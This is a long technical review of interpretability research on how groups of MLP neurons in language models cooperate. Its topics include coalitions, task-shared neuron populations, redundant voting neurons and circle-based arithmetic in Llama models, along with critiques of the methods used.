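It is highest for neurons that are active together but write in unrelated directions. The second is based on removal, which here means resetting a neuron to its weights from before the fine-tuning:

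affinity(A, B) = average of [m − m(without A) − m(without B) + m(without both)]

where m is the score the model would output if it stopped right after that layer. This is the interaction term used earlier to define synergy.

A neuron's value for a possible coalition is its average affinity with its three best partners in that coalition. The algorithm samples many small candidate groups and finds the one with the highest value for each neuron. It then draws arrows from the neuron to its best partners in that group. A set of neurons becomes a coalition if the arrows connect all of them to one another and none leads outside the set. For example, suppose each neuron has only one arrow, and A points to B, B to C, C to A, and D to A. Then A, B and C form a coalition, and D is left for the next round, when A is no longer available.

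A division into coalitions is stable if no other group would give all its members a higher value than their current groups do. Checking every possible group is impossible, so the guarantee is statistical and covers only groups drawn the same way as the samples. In the 2025 preprint, Chowdhury and colleagues drew 800,000 candidates of two to ten neurons. In Llama, a sample of this size pairs the average neuron with at most about 2,000 of the 14,335 others in its layer, so it may miss many good partners.

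### How much synergy the coalitions show

The headline result is that the coalitions' average interaction per pair exceeds that of clustering by 0.29. The clusters come from k-means, which groups neurons with similar activations. The preprint's full results make the advantage look smaller:

| Method | Average interaction per pair, across models and tasks |
|---|---|
| Coalitions, removal-based affinity | 0.09 to 0.16 |
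| Coalitions, weight-based affinity | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Random groups | −0.02 to 0.03 |
| Hierarchical clustering | −0.17 to −0.08 |
| K-means clustering | −0.23 to −0.13 |

Random groups also beat both kinds of clustering. The removal-based coalitions beat random groups by about 0.13, but they were selected using nearly the same quantity that the evaluation measures. The weight-based coalitions are therefore a fairer test, and they beat random groups by only about 0.05, roughly the uncertainty in the figures for random groups.

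A more basic problem is that the measured interactions don't match the formula for the score m. The score is a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates right after the layer, and neurons in one layer only add to the stream. Removing A therefore changes m by the same amount whether or not B is present, so the interaction between any two neurons in the layer should be exactly zero. The measured values aren't zero, so the experiments must include something the formula leaves out, perhaps a normalisation step before the score. The preprint doesn't explain the difference.

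It is also unclear whether these coalitions are synergistic or redundant. When the removal-based affinity is positive, removing both neurons does less damage than the two separate removals added together, as happens when each neuron depends on the other. But the published version describes a positive value the other way round, and the preprint's formula for choosing coalitions has the opposite sign.

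There is better evidence that coalitions matter to the task. On new search queries, resetting one removal-based coalition lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by 0.14 to 0.17, from about 0.75. Resetting a cluster lowered it by 0.03 or 0.04, and resetting a random group by 0.01 or 0.02. The random groups had the same range of sizes as the coalitions, so size doesn't explain the gap. But resetting neurons that each matter separately would produce the same result, so the drop isn't evidence of synergy.

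### Following coalitions from layer to layer

Chowdhury and colleagues also matched each coalition with one in the next layer, using an estimate of how strongly the earlier coalition feeds the later one. They then compared two fractions: how much of the earlier coalition's output goes to the later one, and how much of the later one's input comes from the earlier one. The coalition persists if both fractions are high and vanishes if both are low. If only the input fraction is high, the coalition has split, and if only the output fraction is high, it has merged with others.

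Between 47% and 78% of coalitions vanished from one layer to the next, and most of the rest split. At most 12% persisted, and almost none merged. The researchers interpret this as a sign that later MLP layers filter and refine features more than they combine them.

The estimate is too crude to support much of this. It multiplies the average size of each stream coordinate by the size of the next layer's reading weight, ignoring signs. If a coalition writes (1, 1) and a neuron in the next layer reads along (1, −1), the neuron's reading doesn't change, but the estimate still indicates a strong connection. A coalition that "vanishes" may also still affect later layers, because its output stays in the stream. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that they look only one layer ahead and call the analysis exploratory.

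### Populations of neurons shared between tasks

Another approach is to start with many tasks and find which of them use the same neurons. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, with 46 tasks and six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They chose the tasks to fit four networks that neuroscientists distinguish in the human brain, for language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The researchers therefore chose the behaviours, but not which tasks would share neurons.

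Every prompt has a partner that differs slightly and has a different answer, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". Han and colleagues scored each neuron using attribution patching, which multiplies the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts by a gradient. They added up the scores over each task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

They measured overlap as the number of neurons two tasks share divided by the number that either task uses. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each task has 2,000 neurons, two tasks share about 460 within a domain and 120 across domains, while two random sets of this size would share about two. Related tasks therefore typically share only a minority of their neurons, but even unrelated tasks share far more than chance would produce. Some of this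 overlap may come from neurons that matter for almost every prediction, like the ones Shilov and colleagues removed.

When Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by overlap alone, the clusters closely matched the four domains. Then, while the model did one task, they replaced the activations of another task's top neurons with those from the partner prompt. This lowered accuracy by 25.9% on average when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5% when they were in different domains.

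| Domain | Tasks | Drop within the domain | Drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Formal reasoning accounts for about two thirds of the task pairs within domains, so it dominates the average. If each domain had equal weight, the drop within domains would be about 19%. The contrast holds in all four domains but is much smaller in absolute terms for social reasoning.

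Tasks in one domain also resemble each other on the surface. Nine of the formal tasks are arithmetic in different formats, and seven physical tasks share a template. Han and colleagues report that overlap reflects more than similar wording. As one check, they ran GPT-2, which can't solve the reasoning tasks. It separates language from everything else but doesn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other, so shared vocabulary is an unlikely explanation. The check is weaker evidence against shared types of answer, because a model that can't find the answers is less likely to use the neurons that write them.

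### The weaker separation found earlier

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) found a less clear division. They compared five formal language tasks, which concern grammar and word forms, with five functional ones, which need reasoning or knowledge. For each task, they traced a circuit of attention heads and whole MLP layers in five models. The formal circuits overlapped little with the functional ones, but they also overlapped little with one another, so they found no single language network.

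Hanna and colleagues did find a separation when they tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. Circuits did better on other tasks of their own type, formal or functional, than on tasks of the other type.

Redundancy could explain why two circuits with few parts in common can still perform each other's tasks. Chen and colleagues showed that a minimal circuit keeps only one of several interchangeable links, so two searches can find different parts of the same mechanism. Low overlap between the circuits would then understate how much the tasks share.

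The results of Han and colleagues also differ less than they first seem to. Overlap within their domains is low in absolute terms too, but high compared with overlap across domains. Six of their eight language tasks come from one grammar benchmark, which probably makes shared neurons easier to find. Whole MLP layers are also too coarse to show a division between neurons inside a layer, and Han and colleagues found their reasoning domains in the same middle and late layers.

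### Three meanings of "group"

| | Communities | Coalitions | Task populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why neurons belong together | They are important on the same prompts | They have high affinity with each other | Each is important for the same task |
| Layers | Up to 30 | One | All |
| Size | Up to 128 neurons | Two to more than 150 | 1,311 to 2,523 |
| Groups per neuron | One at each resolution | One | Any number |
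| Test of the group | Necessity and sufficiency on new prompts | Effect of resetting it on new queries | Effect on other tasks |

The scoring rules also affect which forms of cooperation each method can find. Communities can include neurons that oppose each other, because the score ignores the sign of an effect. Han and colleagues include only neurons that support the right answer in their populations. The weight-based affinity for coalitions is zero for two neurons that write in the same or opposite directions, so neurons that repeat or cancel each other's output tend to end up in different coalitions.

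None of the three methods uses functional classes to form groups. Shilov and colleagues label communities by behaviour and don't report how many members are, for example, enrichment or depletion neurons. It isn't clear that anyone has checked the functional classes of the neurons in any set of discovered groups.

The check would be easy to run, because the classes of Gerstner and Schütze depend only on a model's weights, and the weights of Llama-3.1-8B are public. The baseline would have to account for depth, since the mix of classes changes from layer to layer. Suppose 60% of the neurons in some layer are strengthening and the rest weakening. About 5% of random six-neuron groups from that layer would then be all of one kind. A much higher share among the discovered groups would mean that neurons tend to work with others of their own class, while a much lower share would mean that groups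 tend to combine the two. For groups that span several layers, shuffling neurons between communities within each layer would provide this baseline, as Shilov and colleagues already do for their coverage figures.

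## Neurons that vote for the same outcome

The word after "an" has to start with a vowel sound. Shilov and colleagues found a community of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that makes the model follow this rule, and they studied it more closely than any other community. They focused on six of its neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Given "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model ranks "essential" first, with a probability of 0.75. Without the six neurons, it ranks "crucial" first, with a probability of 0.33. "Crucial" fits the meaning but would need "a" before it.

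The full community passes the tests for necessity and sufficiency on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which end in the article "an". To measure how often the community matters after "an", Shilov and colleagues used their unfiltered sample of 8,000 prompts. They intervened only in the six layers, which have 86,016 neurons in total.

| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Mean change in the probability of the model's first choice |
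|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove everything except four "always on" neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The intact model gives its first choice an average probability of 0.57, so a change of 0.42 is large. On most of these prompts, ten neurons can replace all the neurons in six layers.

Removing the six neurons does more damage than removing them together with nearly everything else in their layers, possibly because the other neurons make words that fit the meaning more likely whatever their first letter, such as "crucial". Removing those neurons too would then reduce the push towards wrong words. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. On a few prompts, removing the six changes very little. After "to give you an", for example, the model still predicts "example", probably because it has another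 way to complete stock phrases.

### All 64 combinations of members

Shilov and colleagues then took 100 random prompts on which the group passes the tests. They switched off all neurons outside the group in the six layers, except the four "always on" neurons, and tried all 64 subsets of the group's six members. The table gives the mean KL divergence for the subsets they describe.

| Members kept (by layer) | Members removed | Mean KL divergence |
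|---|---|---|
| All six | None | 0.06 |
| Any five | One | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 2, 8, 12, 13 | 5, 14 | 0.65 |
| 2, 8, 13 | 5, 12, 14 | 2.20 |
| 5, 14 | 2, 8, 12, 13 | 0.07 |
| 5, 12 | 2, 8, 13, 14 | about 0.2 |
| 14 | All the others | 0.68 |
| None | All six | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron is the strongest on its own, but removing it barely weakens the group. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 can replace it, and this pair does better than the four neurons left when those in layers 5 and 14 are removed. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern redundant voting, because the neurons contribute unequal amounts to the same result and can partly substitute for one another.

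The averages are strong evidence that removing one member is harmless on nearly every prompt. KL divergence can't be negative, so even a few large failures would raise the mean. If removing the layer-14 neuron caused a divergence of 4.5 on just one prompt in ten, the mean would rise by about 0.45.

### Votes that may simply add up

Redundancy in KL divergence doesn't imply redundancy in logits, and a rough calculation suggests that these six neurons may be close to additive. Assume that the intact model gives almost all its probability after "an" to words that start with a vowel. Assume also that removing members moves probability to other words without changing the proportions among the vowel-initial ones. If V is the probability left on vowel-initial words, then

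KL = −log V

lead = log(V / (1 − V))

where the lead is the log-odds of a vowel-initial word against any other.

With no members, the divergence of 4.56 gives a V of about 0.01 and a lead of −4.6. The layer-14 neuron alone gives a V of 0.51 and a lead of about zero, so it adds 4.6. The same steps for the other subsets give these contributions:

| Neurons | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|
| Layer 14 | 4.6 |
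| Layer 5 | 3.9 |
| Layer 12 | 2.2 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 together | 2.5 |

If these contributions add, all six members give a lead of about 8.6. Removing the layer-14 neuron would cut the lead to 4.0, but V would still be 0.98 and the divergence would rise by only 0.02. The measured rise was at most 0.01. For the pair in layers 5 and 14, the calculation predicts a divergence only 0.02 higher than for the full group, and the measured difference was 0.01. The calculation somewhat underestimates the divergence for the pair in layers 12 and 14.

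So six neurons that don't interact could produce nearly the whole pattern. The comparison with voting would then be quite literal, since a large majority can lose one vote without changing the result. True substitution would require one neuron to contribute more when another is missing, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

The calculation treats averages over 100 prompts as typical of a single prompt, which may be wrong. The layer-14 neuron's score of 0.68 could mean that the probability of vowel-initial words falls by about half on every prompt, or that about one prompt in seven fails completely. Measuring logits for the same 64 subsets on each prompt would distinguish additive votes from substitution.

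### Direct votes or a relay

The subset results also don't establish how the early members reach the output. They do rule out a strict chain in which each member needs the one before it. The layer-14 neuron has a large effect with the other five off, and the neurons in layers 5 and 12 work without it.

The neurons may still depend on each other more weakly. The layer-5 neuron might raise the layer-14 neuron's activation while also affecting the output by other routes. Attention heads and intervening MLP layers, such as layers 6 and 7, keep running in these tests and could pass a signal on. All six neurons are in the first half of the model, whereas prediction neurons are mostly in late layers. The six may therefore write something like "a vowel comes next", which later neurons turn into higher logits for particular words.

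Shilov and colleagues expect communities to differ. Some may carry out successive steps of a calculation, while others may repeatedly write along one or two shared directions. The researchers leave the question of which communities do which to future work, but the public weights are enough to answer part of it. If the six neurons' output weights point in similar directions, the neurons probably repeat one signal. A second check would be to remove the layer-5 neuron while holding the later members at their normal activations. This would isolate the part of the neuron's effect that doesn't pass through them.

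Enrichment neurons could combine both arrangements. In the late-layer examples that Gerstner and Schütze examined, these neurons write the same concept they read, so they seem to reinforce a prediction already in the stream. Suppose an early neuron writes 1 unit along a direction, and a later one adds half of what it reads there. The early neuron's total contribution is then 1.5, because removing it also reduces the later neuron's output by 0.5.

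### A copying group that depends on one neuron

Removing neurons from other communities has a much larger effect. One community of seven neurons, in four layers between 23 and 27, helps the model repeat a name from earlier in the text. In a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the intact model predicts "Delta" after "should check the" with near certainty. Without the seven neurons, it predicts "location" instead, with a probability of 0.85.

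In the subset test, removing a single layer-23 neuron raised this group's mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. That is equivalent to the probability of the right name falling from nearly 1 to about 0.0006. The other six neurons in the group evidently can't replace this one.

There are at least two possible explanations. The layer-23 neuron is in the group's earliest layer, so the later neurons may need its output, as in an AND gate. Or it may produce nearly all of the group's effect by itself, with the others making small adjustments. Its effect when kept alone would help distinguish between these explanations, but Shilov and colleagues don't discuss it. They suggest that the group may work alongside induction heads, which are attention heads that copy earlier continuations, but they haven't tested this.

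They ran the same test on a nine-neuron group for the plural ending "-s" and on the nine-neuron group that chooses between "is" and "are", and concluded that redundancy varies between groups. Passing the tests for necessity and sufficiency therefore doesn't show whether a group's neurons are interchangeable, whether one dominates while the others help, or whether they all need one another.

### Earlier evidence for combined votes

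The idea that an MLP layer's output combines many separate votes is older than these experiments. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) described each neuron as a memory, in which the reading weight is a key that matches a pattern in the text and the output weight is a value that favours certain next tokens. Later work, including *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), still uses this description.

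Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, using 4,000 random passages. Typically, 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons were active at a time, or roughly 400 to 2,000 neurons. For each layer, they compared the token ranked highest by the layer's summed output with the token ranked highest by each neuron. In every layer, the layer's top token differed from that of every neuron in at least 68% of cases.

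When the contributions of several neurons are summed, the word with the highest total can easily be one that no single neuron raises most. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to "review" and 2 to "article", while another adds 3 to "essay" and 2 to "article". "Article" wins with 4, against 3 for each of the others. This is voting in a broader sense than in the "an" group, because the neurons don't all need to raise the same word most.

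The 68% figure is better evidence for late layers than for early ones. The method converts output weights directly into tokens, and in the lower layers those tokens had almost no relation to the words that followed. A mismatch there may only mean that the neurons' outputs don't yet represent next words. Geva and colleagues also didn't remove any neurons, so they didn't establish how many of the votes were necessary for the prediction.

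In the exceptions, at least one neuron had the same top prediction as the layer. The target was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of these cases, and the passage was shorter than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may store very common patterns.

*We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (Miller and Neo, 2023) describes a possible case. Its neuron promotes the word "an" itself, whereas the Llama group acts after "an" has appeared. Miller and Neo gave GPT-2 Large a prompt about picking fruit from an apple tree, which made "an" the most likely next word, and a matching prompt about a lemon tree, which called for "a". They then copied activations from the apple run into the lemon run. Copying the activation of one neuron in layer 31 recovered 50% of the difference between the logits of "an" and "a", and copying that whole MLP layer's activations recovered 49%.

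On this prompt, then, the rest of the layer added nothing. Over about 10 million tokens of varied text, the model also predicted "an" more often when the neuron was more active. But several other neurons write strongly towards "an", and Miller and Neo suggest that the model may rely on these for other prompts. Because they restored activations in the altered run and didn't remove the neuron from the normal one, their result shows that the neuron can produce much of the preference for "an" by itself, but not whether other neurons would be enough without it.

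Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, searched for replaceable neurons directly. They studied facts such as the capital of Tanzania in two multilingual models, m-BERT and m-GPT. For each fact, they used integrated gradients to find neurons that contribute to the right answer, and kept those that barely lowered the answer's probability when removed alone. They then tested these neurons in pairs and kept every pair that lowered the probability a lot when removed together. They call the neurons in these pairs degenerate knowledge neurons, after a term in biology for different structures that can do the same job.

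The search can produce both false negatives and false positives. Integrated gradients gives low scores to fully redundant neurons, so the first step may discard some of the best candidates. Testing only pairs also misses sets of three or more. Two neurons with additive effects on a logit can pass the test because it measures probability, not the logit itself.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) applied the idea of voting to whole networks. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, then tested the models on a million tokens of text. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Changing the first layer was disastrous, but the models could do without most middle layers. Lad and colleagues propose that many prediction neurons in the second half of a model vote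 for the output, so losing one does little harm.

Deleting layers gives indirect evidence for this, because a model can survive the loss of a layer if other layers duplicate its work, if they compensate for the loss, or if the layer contributed little to most predictions. Lad and colleagues also trained probes on 32 neurons for the word ending "-ing", both individually and in groups. But a probe learns its own weights, so it can benefit from combining neurons that the model never combines. Testing the 64 subsets of the "an" group gives more direct evidence, because each run measures the model's own prediction.

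### Why several neurons might share one job

Researchers have proposed several reasons for redundancy, but have tested none of them properly on groups of neurons.

One possible cause is dropout, a training technique that sets random activations in a network to zero. A model trained this way does better if it doesn't rely on any single activation. Lad and colleagues suspect dropout helps explain why GPT-2 tolerates losing layers better than Pythia does. They also note that GPT-2's layers have fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less. They didn't separate the two causes. Pythia's middle layers are also fairly robust, which suggests that dropout isn't the whole explanation. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they use dropout, then compare how much each depends on single neurons.

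Lad and colleagues also point to the residual stream, which lets a signal skip any layer and still reach the output. Earlier work on image networks with the same design found that they behave like collections of many shallow networks. This explains how several neurons can vote for the same outcome, but one neuron could still do a job alone in a model with a residual stream. The published version of the paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, again finds that damage is worst at the first and last layers, so the residual stream doesn't protect all layers equally.

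Noise from overlapping features may also explain why several neurons vote for the same outcome. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, its activation is an unreliable sign of any one of them. If each neuron adds 1 to the right answer's lead, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, a single neuron would push the wrong way about 16% of the time. The sum of six, with independent noise, would do so about 0.7% of the time. If this explanation is right, the neurons in a group should push the wrong way on different texts. Researchers could check this by recording when each "an" neuron is active in places without "an".

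Shilov and colleagues offer a related speculation, that concentrating a frequent computation in a small group of neurons protects it from interference by other functions. They say their experiments don't test this idea. It would explain why a group is small, but not why it has six members rather than one.

Redundancy could also be a by-product of how models learn. The gradient that raises the right token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, and it acts on every neuron that writes towards that token. Several neurons that each raise the logit a little would therefore strengthen together. Once their combined effect brings p to 0.98, the gradient is only 4% of what it was at 0.50, so there is little pressure to concentrate the effect in one neuron. If this is right, saved copies of a model from different stages of training should show the neurons in a group strengthening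 at about the same time.

Overlap for one prediction may also be less wasteful than it looks because, as Chen, Cao and colleagues argue, two neurons that can replace each other for one fact may each be needed for other facts. They also claim that the overlap makes a model's knowledge more robust, and support this with an experiment in which these neurons help the model detect false statements. The experiment shows that the neurons are useful, but it doesn't test whether storing a fact twice protects it. A better test would compare how well facts with and without such overlap survive the same damage to the model.

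## Neurons that each carry part of a calculation

Each neuron in the "an" group pushes the prediction the same way. Neurons can also produce an answer together when none of them singles it out alone. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 7 and 8, one set of neurons contributes whether the sum is odd or even, another contributes its remainder after division by 5, and so on, and only the combined contributions single out 15. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this calculation to the 28 neurons in layer 18 mentioned earlier, many of which also help the model work out which month comes six months after August.

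### Numbers as positions on circles

A number n can be placed on a clock face with T numbers instead of 12, at the angle 2πn/T. Researchers call its coordinates, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), Fourier features with period T. When T is 10, the numbers 5, 15 and 25 share a position, so the position gives the last digit. When T is 2, the position shows whether a number is odd or even.

The dot product of two positions measures how well a candidate answer c matches a sum n:

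score = cos(2π(c − n)/T)

For 7 + 8, the periods 2, 5 and 10 together give 15 a score of 3 and give 10 a score of −1. But 5 and 25 also score 3. Feucht and colleagues found six periods in Llama: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The table gives all six equal weight.

| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 50 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
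| 14 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| 10 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 3.12 |
| 35 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 3.50 |
| 115 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The circle with period 100 separates 15 from 35 but barely separates it from 14. Shorter periods separate neighbouring numbers. Without period 2, the lead of 15 over 14 would shrink from 2.94 to 0.94. All six periods divide 100, so none of them can separate 15 from 115.

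The real model doesn't weight the circles equally. For example, on a prompt with a sum of 22, the neurons with periods 50 and 100 were almost inactive.

### Modular addition in small networks

Researchers first found this kind of code in small transformers trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed that these networks add angles, a method now called the Clock algorithm. If the two numbers have angles x and y, the sum has the coordinates

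cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The network does this on several circles at once, each with its own frequency (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025).

The same year, Zhong and colleagues found that some networks use a different method, which they called Pizza. It relies on the half-angle (x + y)/2, which a network can get by adding the two positions. Positions at 30° and 90° add up to a vector at 60°, and doubling that angle gives the correct 120°. Positions at 0° and 180° cancel, so the network has to rely on its other circles for such pairs. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) cites later work which found that the MLP doubles the angle by numerical integration, approximating an integral with a sum of many terms.

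Two networks can therefore use circles for the same task but combine their neurons differently, so finding circles in a language model doesn't show which method it uses.

### Where Llama holds the sum

These small networks suggest that Llama might add months on a circle with period 12. It represents months on a circle at the token that names the month. But at the last token, where the model produces its answer, Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle of months until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already combined its two inputs.

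They found where this happens using distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a few directions in the residual stream that hold one chosen quantity. Take the prompts "two months after April" and "six months after October". If certain directions hold the starting month, copying only those from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer "December", two months after October. DAS adjusts the directions until such swaps work, while the model's own weights stay fixed. If h₁ and h₂ are the streams on the two prompts, and the columns of the matrix R are the directions, the swap is

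new stream = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

Feucht and colleagues then counted how often the swap gave the expected answer on new pairs of prompts. Just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping the starting month worked 93% of the time, and swapping the number of months to add worked 98% of the time. After the MLP, the success rate for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer worked 85% of the time. Weekdays and hours gave similar results. In plain addition, swapping the sum worked 97% of the time, but swapping the two inputs worked only 62% and 64% of the time.

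DAS optimizes its directions to make swaps succeed within one task, so swaps between tasks are a stronger test. Copying the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February", the month that 14 wraps around to. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt should likewise give 14. Swaps from months to addition gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never gave a month. The model also distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March. It evidently computes an ordinary sum and then converts it to a month.

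The answers that were 100 too high fit the table above, where 15 and 115 have the same score. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs a hundreds digit for months, weekdays or hours.

### The 28 neurons and what they write

To find the neurons that write the sum, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output weight lies along the directions that DAS found for it:

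write score = ‖Rᵀ w_out‖ / ‖w_out‖

With 16 directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, a random output weight would score about 0.06. In plain addition, 28 of the layer's neurons scored above 0.4, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. At the same threshold, the sets for hours, months and weekdays were smaller, and all but one of their neurons were among the 28. In the earlier check, attribution scores recovered most of these neurons without using the DAS directions.

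The 28 neurons fall into six sets, one for each period. In the period-10 set, for example, a neuron's activation rises and falls once each time the sum increases by ten, and its output weight lies mostly in the plane of the period-10 circle. The output weights of different sets are at right angles to one another, so one set doesn't change another's total.

Within a set, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on the circle. Suppose one neuron writes along the cosine axis of the period-5 circle and another along the sine axis. For a sum of 16, at an angle of 72°, their activations should be about 0.31 and 0.95. For 19, the first neuron would have the same activation, but the second would be at −0.95. The real period-5 set has six neurons that write in less neatly aligned directions, and their combined vector turns roughly as it should when the starting hour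 changes.

Feucht and colleagues tested the 28 neurons by changing activations only in layer 18. The table shows the model's accuracy. In the tasks about time, the amount added was at most one full cycle.

| Task | Normal | Only the 28 kept | The 28 set to zero | Their signs reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of numbers up to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% | 4% |
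| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% | 14% |

The 28 neurons make up 0.2% of the layer but account for most of its contribution to these tasks. Accuracy stays above chance without them, so other neurons or layers must also contribute. Reversing their signs lowers accuracy more than removing them does, probably because it moves each set's vector to the opposite side of its circle and so produces a wrong answer.

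Removing only the two neurons with period 2 shifts probability from the right answer to its neighbours, as expected from the table for 7 + 8. One of the two neurons responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* gives an example that looks similar. In a text that mentions 43 cases, 40 of them at the border, removing an eight-neuron addition community changes the model's next word from "three" to "four".

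Feucht and colleagues also tested the circles by intervening on them. They trained probes to find the sine and cosine directions in plain addition, then used those directions to write a different sum into the stream during questions about months, weekdays and hours. On average, the answers moved to the new sum. But they had to make the vectors ten times their normal length, and the method largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". Later layers probably also use information that isn't in these circles.

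### How gated neurons could add angles

The Clock formulas need products such as cos x cos y, and a gated neuron multiplies its two readings. In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading weight for the starting hour and the other for the number of hours to add. For example, one neuron's gate opens when the starting hour is a multiple of five, while its linear input responds when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The other 11 neurons read both inputs with both weights, as all 28 do in plain addition.

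A single gated neuron can't compute these products exactly, because Swish blocks most of a negative gate reading. Two neurons can, thanks to the identity

Swish(t) − Swish(−t) = t

Two neurons with the same linear reading l but opposite gate weights and opposite output weights together write t × l along one direction, where t is the first neuron's gate reading. This holds whatever the signs of t and l. The two Clock formulas contain four products, so computing them this way would take eight neurons per circle. The period-5 set has only six neurons, and the vector they write is only roughly right, so the model must use a less exact method.

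Feucht and colleagues suggest only that dividing the inputs helps the model use multiplication. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that Llama-3.1-8B and two other models use the Clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two angles.

If the model keeps the sum in different directions from its inputs, neurons like these would belong to Gerstner and Schütze's orthogonal output class, whose neurons write along neither of the directions they read. The cosines between the 28 neurons' weights would show whether they do.

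### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give a very different description in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argue that Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Feucht and colleagues' model, does arithmetic by combining many simple rules, each carried out by individual neurons, rather than by using a single algorithm or a memorised list of answers.

For each of the four basic operations, they took the 200 most important neurons in each of the last 16 layers and looked at which prompts activate them most. They defined five types of heuristic:

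| Type | When the neuron responds |
|---|---|
| Range | An input or the result lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | An input or the result leaves a certain remainder, for example when it is even |
| Pattern | The digits fit a template, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Identical operands | The two inputs are equal |
| Multi-result | The answer is one of two to four particular numbers (division only) |

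A neuron receives a label if more than 60% of the prompts that activate it most strongly fit that label's rule, and it can have several labels. About 91% of the neurons received at least one. Neurons that respond to a combination of both inputs often raise the logits of the matching answers directly. Those that respond to one input tend to write information for later neurons.

For the prompt "226 − 68 =", researchers found a neuron that raises the scores of the numbers from 150 to 180. If a second neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of those from 130 to 160, then 158 is the only number that all three raise. Each increase can be small, because the right answer needs only the highest total score.

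Nikankin and colleagues then removed all the neurons of one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on prompts that fit the heuristic, and by less on other prompts. They attribute the remaining accuracy partly to other heuristics that still support the right answer. So they also removed neurons from all the heuristics that apply to a given prompt, which lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number from heuristics that don't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they tested.

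### Whether the two accounts conflict

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes these as two opposing camps, one for algorithms and one for heuristics. Much of the difference may come from how researchers describe the same neurons. For example, if a neuron from the period-10 set is most active when the sum ends in 6, Nikankin and colleagues' method would label it a pattern neuron, because the prompts that activate it most all fit the template "ends in 6". The same method would label a period-2 neuron a modulo neuron.

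The two accounts may also describe different stages of one process. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in GPT-J, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 mostly read the two inputs and build a representation of the sum, while those in layers 19 to 27 mostly read that sum and raise the answer's logit. If Llama works similarly, Feucht and colleagues' layer 18 neurons build the sum, and many later neurons that look like result heuristics read it.

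Some heuristics don't fit the six periods, though. A neuron with a period of 100 that responds to results from 150 to 180 should respond equally to results from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. If it responds only to results from 150 to 180, it needs a longer period or a signal that grows with the number. Nikankin and colleagues also included heuristics based on remainders after division by 3, 7 and 11, which fit none of the six periods. Some of these may matter only for multiplication or division.

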